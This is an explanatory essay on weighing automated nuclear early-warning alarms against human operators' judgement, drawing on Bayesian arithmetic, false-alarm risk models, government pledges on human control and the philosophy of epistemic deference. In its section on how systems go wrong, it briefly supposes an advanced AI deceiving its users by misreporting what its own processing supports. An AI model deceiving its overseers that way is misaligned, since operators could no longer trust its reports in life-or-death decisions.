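# Whether to trust an automated strategic warning system over human judgement when the two disagree

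## What happens when a warning system and its operators disagree

A strategic warning system is the network of sensors, computers and people that a state uses to try to detect an attack, especially a nuclear one, early enough to respond. Satellites, radars and intelligence services collect more data than any staff could read, so computers do most of the initial sorting. An automated strategic system is the computer part of this network. It combines sensor data or intelligence and reports a threat to the state or recommends a response. The operator is the person who receives its report and must pass it on, act on it or reject it.

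The system and its operator agree almost every day, because nothing is happening. The difficult case is when the system reports an attack, the operator finds no sign of one in any other available source, and only a few minutes remain. A missile fired from one continent at another takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Checking and telephoning use up part of that time. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, faced this situation in 1983 and correctly judged the report false, but another operator in his position might reject a true report.

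The more likely an operator would be to see a real attack, the more her seeing nothing counts against the alarm. An officer whose own radar covers the missiles' path and shows nothing has strong evidence that the alarm is false. If the system is her only source, she has much less. States build these systems to detect what people cannot, so operators will often be in this weaker position. Even then, an operator may have some evidence from world politics, because attacks tend to come out of a crisis and a quiet week makes one less likely.

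### From the sensor to the alert

Launch detection usually begins when infrared sensors on satellites register the heat of a rocket motor soon after ignition. Software filters out known heat sources, compares the rest with the brightness and movement of a missile plume, and projects a path. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. A data fusion program then identifies which reports from separate sensors come from the same object, and estimates how many missiles are in flight and where they will land. If the result passes a threshold that the designers set in advance, an alert goes to officers at a warning centre, who assess it and report to whoever commands the weapons. The whole system, including the orders sent back out to the forces, is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

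*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts the uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications into strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Targeting has little bearing on a disagreement over whether a threat exists. Strategic warning includes both detecting launches and inferring intentions, and operators have very different means of checking each.

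A launch-detection system reports a physical event. Other sensors can check whether missiles are in the air, and within the hour everybody knows whether the report was correct.

A model that infers an enemy's intentions uses indirect signs, such as troop movements, communications and leaders' behaviour, to estimate how likely the enemy is to attack. The Soviet RYAN model of the 1980s was an early example. Operators cannot check the estimate by looking for a single event. If no attack comes, it may still be unclear whether the model was wrong, because the enemy may have planned an attack and then decided against it.

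AI decision support systems analyse the situation for a commander and may also recommend what to do. A recommendation to raise the alert level combines an estimate of the threat with a judgement that the threat justifies the risks of a higher alert. An operator who rejects it may doubt the estimate, or may accept the estimate but think the response too dangerous. Unless the system presents the estimate and the judgement separately, nobody can tell from the refusal which one the operator disputes.

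### Four outcomes, and the difference between belief and action

Whatever the type of system, its report and the facts can combine in four ways.

| | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| The system reports a threat | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| The system reports nothing | Miss | Correct silence |

The table leaves out the operator. If she disbelieves a correct alarm, the state is about as badly off as if the system had reported nothing. So "miss" will mean a real threat that the system fails to report, or one that it reports but people disbelieve.

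Designers can make a warning system miss fewer real attacks by making it more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. Su and colleagues expect greater reliance on AI to increase the risks from both kinds of error, and they add that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may itself push states to automate sooner. No state has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so experience can show how often a nuclear warning system raises false alarms, but not directly how often it would catch a real attack. This makes the system's calibration, the agreement between its stated probabilities and how often the stated events happen, very hard to establish.

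Believing an alarm and acting on it are separate decisions. Belief starts from the base rate, which is the probability of the threat before considering the alarm. The alarm then changes that probability according to its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the alarm is if the threat is real than if it is not. Action also depends on the harm a response could cause or prevent. Each response has a decision threshold, the probability of a real threat above which the response is worth its risk, and these thresholds differ widely. An officer who puts the chance of a real attack at one in twenty should wake her superior, but hardly anyone would say that a president should launch missiles on the same figure. An operator can therefore disbelieve an alarm and still be right to report it along with her doubts.

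Deference means adopting the system's assessment in place of one's own, and an override is a human decision to reject its recommendation. Either can be the right choice. Automation bias is the error of relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is the error of rejecting the advice more than its accuracy warrants. Because both definitions depend on the system's accuracy, nobody can diagnose either error from behaviour alone. An officer who accepts every alarm shows automation bias if the system is poor, but she may be doing exactly what she should if it is nearly perfect.

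### Three ways a system can be wrong

The simplest cause of a wrong report is a fault in a component, such as a failed circuit, a loose cable, or a programming error that turns a zero into another number. Engineers can often find such a fault by testing the parts, and a second system built from different parts is unlikely to share it.

A system can also be wrong even when every part of it works. The sensor measures something real, the software processes the measurement as its designers intended, and the conclusion is false because the designers never foresaw that input. For instance, a gas fire might look like a rocket plume to a satellite whose designers had considered only forest fires. Self-tests can't detect this kind of error because no part has failed.

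For systems that learn from data, unforeseen input is probably the larger worry. History contains few nuclear crises, and Su and colleagues report a common concern that this leaves too little data to train such models properly. Any real crisis is therefore likely to differ from the training data, making the model least reliable when a state most needs it. Su and colleagues also raise the "black box" problem, which is that people have difficulty tracing how such a model got from its input to its conclusion. An operator who cannot trace the reasoning cannot easily spot that the system has mistaken one thing for another.

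The remaining cause is deception, which differs from the other two because someone intends the error. An adversary may feed false signals to a sensor, break into the network or corrupt the data from which a model learns. The aim could be to raise a false alarm that provokes a rash response, or to hide a real attack. An independent channel, meaning a second source of evidence that does not share the first one's causes of error, otherwise works well as a remedy, but it is less effective here because a deceiver can target several sources at once. A failed circuit in one radar would not affect a second radar of a different make, but an enemy who has studied both might be able to deceive both. An advanced AI system might also deceive its users by reporting something other than what its own processing supports. That would require a different kind of check, because the operator would also have to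 doubt the system's account of its reasoning.

### How far AI has entered nuclear warning

Governments keep the details of their warning systems secret, so the public evidence comes mostly from what informed people are willing to say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises an unclassified workshop that thirty officials, academics and other specialists attended in Washington in February 2025. Participants broadly agreed that parts of nuclear command systems already use AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. In the United States this is "classic" AI, which follows rules that programmers wrote. Among other tasks, it combines data from several command centres for tactical early warning. The military is probably exploring machine learning as well. Participants were unsure whether it is considering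 generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

The workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses and ranked planning, targeting and decision support higher. That ranking is reasonable for rule-based fusion, since an engineer can read the rules. However, it is hard to reconcile with the workshop's view that AI output is of less concern when people can validate it and are under no time pressure. A launch alarm comes with extreme time pressure and often little chance to validate anything. If learned models replace the written rules, early warning will start to look like one of the high-risk uses.

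Participants also disagreed about how AI would affect the time available to leaders. Some hoped faster analysis would give leaders longer to think, while others feared it would encourage quicker decisions and so shorten the time in practice. Participants knew of no process or metric by which the US government could assess a proposal to add AI to nuclear command.

Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told the website War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on some of them, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis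 shapes what leaders believe about an enemy before any alarm sounds. An AI system with no place in nuclear command can therefore still affect how those leaders interpret an alarm.

### What governments have promised

Official promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern human control. The United States made the first in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the country to keeping a "human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year, according to Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

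On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, but Vaddi would not call it an agreement. The sentence covers only the final decision, so it is narrower than the American text of 2022, in which the word "informing" arguably covers the warning system too.

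The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put this into effect. It lists malfunction, intrusion and automation bias among the dangers, though it oddly attributes the bias to training data and algorithm design rather than to the operator. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained.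 These governments probably did not want the Assembly to set the terms. The vote is poor evidence that they want machines in charge, since the United States, Britain and France had already promised human control in their own words.

India told the Assembly's disarmament debate on 19 October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a month later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The understanding calls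 for human involvement, which is weaker than human control. It covers military action in general, and Bessent described the leaders' talk about nuclear arsenals separately.

No joint text of the understanding has surfaced. The declaration that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin the day before promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints it in full. The omission proves little, because Russia was a party to the declaration but, according to Bessent, not to the understanding.

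Governments have yet to define human control. Su and colleagues find that some may mean a human in the loop, usually a person who must approve an action before it happens, and others a human on the loop, who supervises and can step in. Even a precise definition would not help operators decide whether to believe a warning. Chris McGuire, a former US official who helped draft American policy, told ChinaTalk that AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. That division of labour is coherent, but the president must still work out whether the machine is right. Human control gives the president the last word, even if he launches on a false alarm or dismisses a true one.

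## How much an alarm should change belief, and when to act on it

Anyone who has to decide whether an alarm is right can use Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The rule then takes one multiplication:

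Odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives the odds before the alarm. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the system catches real attacks and how often it raises false alarms. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the American command and warning network, defines probability as a degree of belief, so an attack can have a probability even though none has ever happened.

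### The same alarm on a quiet day and in a crisis

Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. An alarm's likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. On a quiet day, the chance that an attack will begin in any given hour might be one in a million. An alarm would raise the odds to about 1 to 101, a probability of only about 1%.

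Over a million hours of a quiet period, there would be one real attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 101 would be real.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack in any given hour to one in 1,000, the odds of an attack after an alarm are 9,900 to 999, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%. The machine's reliability hasn't changed, so an operator who knew its accuracy perfectly could not tell which of the two figures to believe without also knowing something about world politics.

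These numbers are invented, but the false alarm rate, a little under one a year, is realistic. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that between 1977 and 1983 the American system produced either zero or two "threat assessment conferences" a year, which also averages a little under one. Officers hold such a conference when a second type of sensor backs up the first. The crisis base rate of one in 1,000 per hour describes a very dangerous crisis, since it adds up to a 27% chance of attack over thirteen days, the usual length given for the Cuban Missile Crisis.

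Engineers who want operators to believe the system's alarms will usually gain most by reducing false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to one hour in 100,000 would raise the quiet-day figure from 1% to 9%, while raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would leave it at 1%. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi also warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat. Even a perfect launch detector would go off for a test launch, which would be a false alarm if the question is whether an attack has begun.

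A crisis may also make the alarm less reliable. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods both the United States and Russia require satellites and radar to agree before considering a launch, but that in a crisis they accept evidence from either. If a change like this made false alarms ten times as common, the 91% in the example would fall to about 50%. So the operator can't raise the base rate in a crisis and keep the peacetime likelihood ratio.

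### When a second sensor is silent

Suppose that during the crisis the operator also has a radar that would show 95% of real attacks and that shows nothing 99% of the time when there is no attack. After the alarm, the radar shows nothing. The probability of this is 5% if the attack is real and 99% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 to 20. The odds of an attack were 10 to 1 and are now 1 to 2, which means the probability has fallen from 91% to about 33%.

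If the radar had shown missiles, that reading would have had a likelihood ratio of 95 and raised the probability of an attack to 99.9%. On a quiet day, however, an attack is so improbable to begin with that the alarm and the radar together would raise its probability to just under 50%, even though both are good sensors.

The ratios can be multiplied like this only if the radar is independent of the first sensor. *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter, who thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a way of failing. If one software error put missiles on both screens, the second screen would add no further evidence of an attack.

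Silence can mislead for the same reason. If an enemy had an even chance of blinding the radar without the operator noticing, the radar would stay silent in about half of real attacks, and its silence would lower the probability of an attack only from 91% to 84%.

According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, quoted in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), officers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, counted an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. They worried that saboteurs might have caused it. This is sound if outages are more common when an attack is under way. But ordinary breakdowns also happen during crises, and the rule turns each of them into a partial false alarm.

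Blair also reports that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. Some rule of this kind makes sense, because intelligence that an enemy is likely to attack works much like a base rate. But Blair saw that high tension and a single false alarm could together produce a confident but false report of an attack. A leader who then added her own sense of the tension to that report would be counting the tension twice.

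### What "I see nothing" is worth

An operator's failure to see a threat is also evidence, and the same rule applies to it. If she never sees an attack that isn't there, the likelihood ratio of her seeing nothing is the share of real attacks she would miss.

| Share of real attacks she would notice | Probability of attack after the crisis alarm, if she sees nothing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 83% |
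| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 9% |

Her failure to see a threat is evidence against an attack only to the extent that she would have seen a real one. If she would notice only 5% of attacks, seeing nothing barely lowers the 91% probability, however sincere and experienced she is. If she would notice 90% of them, seeing nothing gives her good reason to doubt the alarm. So before overriding the system, she should ask what she would expect to see by now if the attack were real.

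How much to believe a satellite alarm can change within minutes, because a ground radar can't detect a missile that is still below its horizon. If the radar shows nothing three minutes after the alarm, that may be no evidence against it, but if the radar still shows nothing ten minutes later, that may be strong evidence that the alarm is false.

An intelligence analyst's failure to see evidence of a threat is often a weak reason to dismiss an alarm, because her agency may hold evidence that nobody has examined or put together. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) cites a 2014 finding that the US Navy was using as little as 5% of the data its sensors collected. It also describes the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962 loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts did not put the photographs together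 until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Before then, an analyst could truthfully have said she saw no sign of warheads in Cuba, even though her agency already had the evidence. If a computer had matched the photographs and reported warheads, her failure to see any would have been a poor reason to reject the report.

An operator who doubts an alarm may still have good reason to, even if the system draws on a thousand sources and she has only one. If her source would reveal nine out of ten attacks and shows no sign of one, the odds of an attack fall tenfold.

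### From belief to action

To find the decision threshold, let p be the probability of a real attack, H the harm of acting on a false alarm and M the harm of not acting on a real one. Each harm measures how much worse the mistake is than the right choice would have been. Acting brings an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, and not acting brings p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

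p > H / (H + M)

A needless check does little harm. If ignoring a real attack would be 1,000 times as bad as making a needless check, then checking is justified whenever the probability of an attack is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. After the quiet-day alarm, that probability is 1%, about ten times the threshold, so an operator who thinks the alarm is 99% likely to be false should still check and report it.

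Retaliation is at the other extreme, because a launch on a false alarm starts a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. Holding fire during a real attack is also terrible, but retaliation can't stop missiles already on their way, so M includes only the harm that launching at once could still prevent. If H is 20 times M, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%, and the crisis alarm at 91% falls short. Launching at 91% makes sense only if starting a nuclear war by mistake is less than about ten times as bad as holding fire under attack.

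M depends heavily on whether a country's forces can survive a first strike. A president who will still have missile submarines at sea after an attack can retaliate later and loses little by waiting, but if every weapon sits in a silo that the enemy can hit, waiting may mean losing the ability to respond. One analysis in the James Martin Center's summary concluded that enough of the American forces and their command network would survive to assure massive retaliation, even if delayed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that keeping missiles ready for rapid launch greatly raises the risk of a mistake and has "no appreciable benefits to national security".

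Nuclear planners had a serious counterargument. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, they could not rule out that an attack would paralyse the command system, and retaliation would be much weaker even if the system still worked. Surviving submarines are of limited use if no order reaches them, so better communications would lower M, just as better submarines would. On ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discussed the possibility that future AI could make submarines easier to find, which would raise M.

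Waiting is also valuable when more evidence is coming. In the crisis example, a radar reading will change the 91% to either 99.9% or 33%. If the threshold for acting is 95%, the reading determines whether to act, so a president who can safely wait for it should. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* examines the same choice for an intelligence analyst, who can warn her superior now or wait until she knows more. The warning's reliability should also influence policy long before an alarm. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compare four response policies, ranging from launching as soon as officers have assessed an attack to launching only on impact, and find that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning information is.

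The formula treats p as fixed while the president decides, but the enemy is watching and may react. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how two rational opponents might each become more likely to strike because each fears that the other fears an attack. Putting bombers in the air after a doubtful alarm may look like a minor precaution with a low threshold. But if the enemy takes it as preparation for a strike, it makes an enemy attack more likely, and H should include that risk.

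### The trouble with base rates

One objection is that nobody knows the base rate of an event that has never happened. "One in a million" is a guess, so the rule's answer is less precise than it looks.

If every year carried the same risk, sixty years without an attack would put the yearly probability below about 5%, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the hourly probability is about six in a million, and an alarm from the invented system would mean a 5% chance of attack. These figures average over calm and tense years, so they are a poor guide to the risk on any particular afternoon. *What Are the Odds* (2013) argues that classical statistics is "woefully inadequate" for estimates from so little data and recommends Bayesian methods, which allow analysts to combine sparse data with judgement. The judgement is still a guess, but it is stated openly, so others can dispute it.

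Hellman, who applied the risk analysis used for nuclear reactors to deterrence, argues that estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can still be useful. In the example, this is true for some decisions. If the quiet-day base rate is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the probability after an alarm is between 0.01% and 50%. That whole range is below the 95% threshold for retaliation, so even a rough base rate is enough to rule out launching. In the crisis, an error of only a factor of ten puts the probability between 50% and 99%, which spans the threshold, so a rough base rate can't settle whether to launch. A more accurate warning system would only partly remove this limit on what Bayes' rule can do.

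Another objection is that a clever enemy would attack on a quiet day because the victim would disbelieve the alarm. This is a good reason not to set the quiet-day base rate at nearly zero. Raising it tenfold, to one in 100,000 per hour, brings the probability of an attack after an alarm to 9%. That would justify urgent checks and perhaps moving the president to safety, but it is still far below any sensible threshold for a launch. A surprise attack also makes sense only if it prevents retaliation. Forces that can survive an attack therefore make the enemy less likely to try one, and make it safer for the victim to doubt the alarm.

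### A model of war by false alarm

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often leaders would act on a false alarm. Their model uses the American procedure for handling alarms and assumes that Russia's is roughly equivalent. When one sensor reports an attack, officers hold a missile display conference to investigate. If a second sensor confirms the report, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they then have high confidence in the report, they call a missile attack conference, brief the president and ask for a decision.

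The calculation is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. For each kind of false alarm, the model multiplies the yearly rate by the probability that an alarm passes every later stage, including the decision to launch. It then adds up the results. In a crisis, an alarm from one sensor can also become dangerous if officers fail to resolve it in time. The model assumes that they take 3.5 minutes on average, give or take 2.5, and that the chance that an alarm is still unresolved falls exponentially with time. With 16 minutes to decide, only about 1% of alarms would remain unresolved. For missiles from a submarine close to Russia, the model assumes that Russian leaders would have almost no time, so nearly all such alarms would remain unresolved.

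The other main inputs, according to their 2013 preprint and the supplement, were as follows:

- **False alarms:** between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year and either zero or two threat assessment conferences, from American records for 1977 to 1983.
- **Crises:** most likely one every 50 years, with a range from none to three, each lasting 13 to 30 days.
- **Nuclear terrorism that looks like a Russian or American attack:** estimates based on a survey of security experts.
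- **The decision to launch:** any probability from 0 to 1 in a crisis, with an average of one half. In calm periods the average is one third.

The last input is the weakest. Barrett and colleagues knew of no case in which leaders had faced such a decision in a crisis, and of only one in calm times, when Russian leaders did not launch after a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm in 1995. They began by treating every probability as equally likely and updated on that single case. This is a standard way to express ignorance, but the average of one half comes from the starting assumption and is not evidence that a president would launch half the time.

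They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing different inputs from these ranges each time. In the "Danger Calm" version, leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time. In the "Safe Calm" version, leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis.

| Yearly probability of a launch on a false alarm | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
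| Median if both countries move missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both countries lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The intervals are so wide that the medians deserve little trust, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on single values. The trends are useful. In the model, moving the submarines to give leaders more time cuts the median risk by two thirds or more. Refusing to believe any alarm in calm times halves the mean risk, although the model's crises are rare and short.

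Several assumptions could push the figures in either direction. The false alarm data were already thirty years old, because NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. The crisis rate relies heavily on Cold War data and may be too high for later decades. On the other hand, the model leaves out many ways a system could fail. As a check, the team calculated that 37 years without such a war would count against a model with a best estimate above 8% a year. Their model passes this check, but almost any model that was not wildly pessimistic would also pass.

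The model also estimates the risk of believing a false alarm but not the risk of disbelieving a real one. It can therefore support the case for more time and more checking, but it can't show how sceptical a leader should be.

Some analysts would use such calculations to regulate AI in nuclear command. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, modelled on safety targets for civil reactors. American regulators set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Barrett and colleagues' mean estimate of the risk of nuclear war is 20,000 times as high. A ceiling would force governments to state how much risk they accept, which promises of human control do not. Verifying that they stayed below it would be much harder, because decades without an accident would be likely whether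 the annual risk was one in a million or one in a thousand.

### The argument from short warning time

The arguments so far for checking an alarm assume that there is time to check it. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that there may soon not be. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, while missiles take half an hour or less. They expect that stealthy cruise missiles and manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, will leave a president perhaps six minutes. They suggest that the United States may need an AI system that detects an attack, selects a response the president has approved in advance, and orders it.

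Their *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, describes the idea in more detail. In peacetime, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president which of those responses best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before any data went forward, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

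O'Brien disputes that new weapons have shortened leaders' warning time, and he opposes an automated system as the remedy. He points out that Russia's hypersonic glider is slower over a long flight path than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades. An automated system would also depend on data that an enemy can falsify before a war and cut off once it begins. He would rather protect the people who decide, with mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft, or sealed orders aboard submarines.

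Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics demand perfection from AI while people make mistakes under stress and fall into groupthink. In his view, layers of protection have prevented nuclear mistakes so far, and an AI system would need them too. This is a fair point, and the invented example shows how much a second layer could help. If the system launched automatically on its own alarm, a thirteen-day crisis would carry about a 3% chance of an accidental war. If the radar also had to agree, the chance would fall to about 0.03%, provided that the two never shared a cause of error. However, the pair would miss more attacks, detecting only 94% of them. Algorithms of different designs may be much less independent than a satellite and a radar, especially if engineers train them on the same few launches and simulations.

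An automatic response might also deter an attack. The reasoning, as a contributor to War on the Rocks explains it, is that an enemy has less incentive to test a rival's nerve if the response does not depend on it. Automatic mode could make war less likely overall if it reduced the chance of a deliberate attack by more than it raised the chance of an accidental war, but nobody has measured either quantity. However, the enemy might fear the system's mistakes and strike first.

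Short warning time weakens the case for waiting. It can raise M, and so lower the threshold for acting, and it can force a president to decide at a probability of 91% when a few more minutes would have raised it to 99.9% or lowered it to 33%. But it doesn't make the alarm more likely to be true. Faster processing helps if people use the minutes it saves to look for more evidence, which they could do in manual mode but not in automatic mode.

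Lowther and McGiffin themselves list another option, which is to build forces that can survive a surprise attack and respond afterwards, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. They object that this would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But an automatic launch could save the people under the incoming missiles only by deterring the attack. Survivable forces can deter it too, and they don't require anyone to believe an alarm within six minutes.

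## Arguments for and against deferring to a better-informed source

An operator can use Bayes' rule to weigh what she sees against what the machine reports. But some philosophers argue that when a source is right much more often than a person is, she does best to set her own evidence aside and believe the source. Others reply that even an excellent source only adds to the evidence she already has. Both groups developed their arguments with human authorities in mind, from doctors to the Catholic Church, and the arguments have only recently been applied to machines.

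### Preemption and the track-record argument

Preemption is the view that a recognised authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. Joseph Raz used the idea to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that an authority's word replaces other reasons, but thinks she models belief too closely on obedience. Belief differs from obedience because a government can settle which side of the road people drive on just by deciding, but a warning system can't make an attack real by reporting one.

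*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2015) describes Zagzebski's thesis that a person who realises that an authority believes a claim should believe it too. On this thesis, the authority's belief then replaces all the person's earlier reasons on the question. This holds whatever the content of the belief, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had the same reason to believe the opposite.

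According to a review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, deference is justified by the believer's own "conscientious judgment" that she will do better by trusting the authority than by working the matter out herself. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so a warning system could easily be one. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) explains that she wanted to show that belief on authority is compatible with autonomy. An operator who defers still uses her own judgement to decide which source to trust.

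The main argument for preemption is that if a source reliably outperforms you, any compromise between its view and yours is likely to make you less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces this argument to Raz and Zagzebski.

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and a person 70% of the time, that an attack and no attack are equally likely beforehand, and that the two make their errors independently. Over 1,000 cases they will disagree in 320. The machine will be right in 285 of those and the person in 35. If the person always follows the machine, she will be right in 950 cases. If she follows her own view in one disagreement out of ten, picked at random, she will be right in 925.

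The argument works for anyone who can't tell the 35 cases where only the human is right from the 285 where only the machine is right. Someone who could pick out exactly those 35 would be right 985 times and beat the machine. The psychologist Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, in which an observer knows of an injury that a formula leaves out, is one such exception. So preemption depends on the claim that people usually can't recognise the exceptions, which only observation can settle.

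The record also has to show how often the system's alarms are correct in conditions like today's. The hypothetical system in the previous section gives a false alarm in only one hour out of 10,000, yet on a quiet day about 99% of its alarms are false. An operator who always denied that an attack was coming would be right in even more hours than the system, so overall accuracy would favour deferring to her, which is absurd because she would miss every attack.

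### Weighing the machine's verdict with one's own evidence

Lange names Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy among the philosophers who defend a total evidence view. They accept that an authority's verdict should carry great weight, but they think people should weigh it together with their own reasons. Jäger calls Zagzebski's position a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted subjects to submit their judgement to a sovereign's.

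Lange reports several objections to preemption, the view that a person should replace her own reasons with an authority's judgement. One is that authorities make mistakes and may overlook a reason that a non-expert happens to have. Lackey worries about people in a corrupt community who have learned to trust the wrong authorities, because preemption makes it hard for them to reassess those authorities. Jäger and Dormandy object that someone who drops her own reasons loses the basis for her beliefs and may gain only a verdict in its place.

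In the example, the total evidence view still usually favours the machine. The machine's report has a likelihood ratio of 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), and the person's contrary view has a ratio of 3/7 (0.3 divided by 0.7). Combined, they give odds of about 8 to 1 that the machine is right, a probability of 89%. A preemptionist who set her confidence equal to the machine's accuracy would reach the same verdict with 95% confidence.

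| | Confidence in the machine's verdict under preemption | Confidence under the total evidence view |
|---|---|---|
| The person disagrees | 95% | 89% |
| The person agrees | 95% | 98% |

The difference can change what she ought to do. If she doubts the alarm, preemption would justify a response with a threshold of 92%, but the total evidence view would not. If she agrees with the machine, the total evidence view would put her confidence at 98%, enough to justify a launch under the previous section's retaliation threshold of 20/21, while preemption would leave it just below that threshold. Preemption therefore doesn't always make a launch easier to justify, because it requires her to ignore her own evidence even when it confirms the alarm.

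The total evidence view is better on the arithmetic alone, because evidence that a person weighs correctly can't make her beliefs less accurate on average, so she has no reason to discard it. The case for preemption has to be that people weigh evidence badly. Suppose the source is right 95% of the time, and she is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 98% of the time. She will side with herself in every disagreement and be right in 700 cases out of 1,000 instead of 950. Preemption would prevent this, though she would lose a little information. This is a serious argument, but it supports preemption more as a rule for people who overrate themselves than as a theory of what evidence supports.

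Weighing the evidence gives a different verdict from deferring to the machine when the evidence against the machine is strong enough. If four independent people, each right 70% of the time, all see no attack, their combined likelihood ratio is about 30 to 1 against an attack, compared with the machine's 19 to 1 for one, so they are 61% likely to be right. Three such people would not outweigh the machine. The silent radar of the previous section, whose likelihood ratio for an attack is about 1 to 20, would just outweigh it alone.

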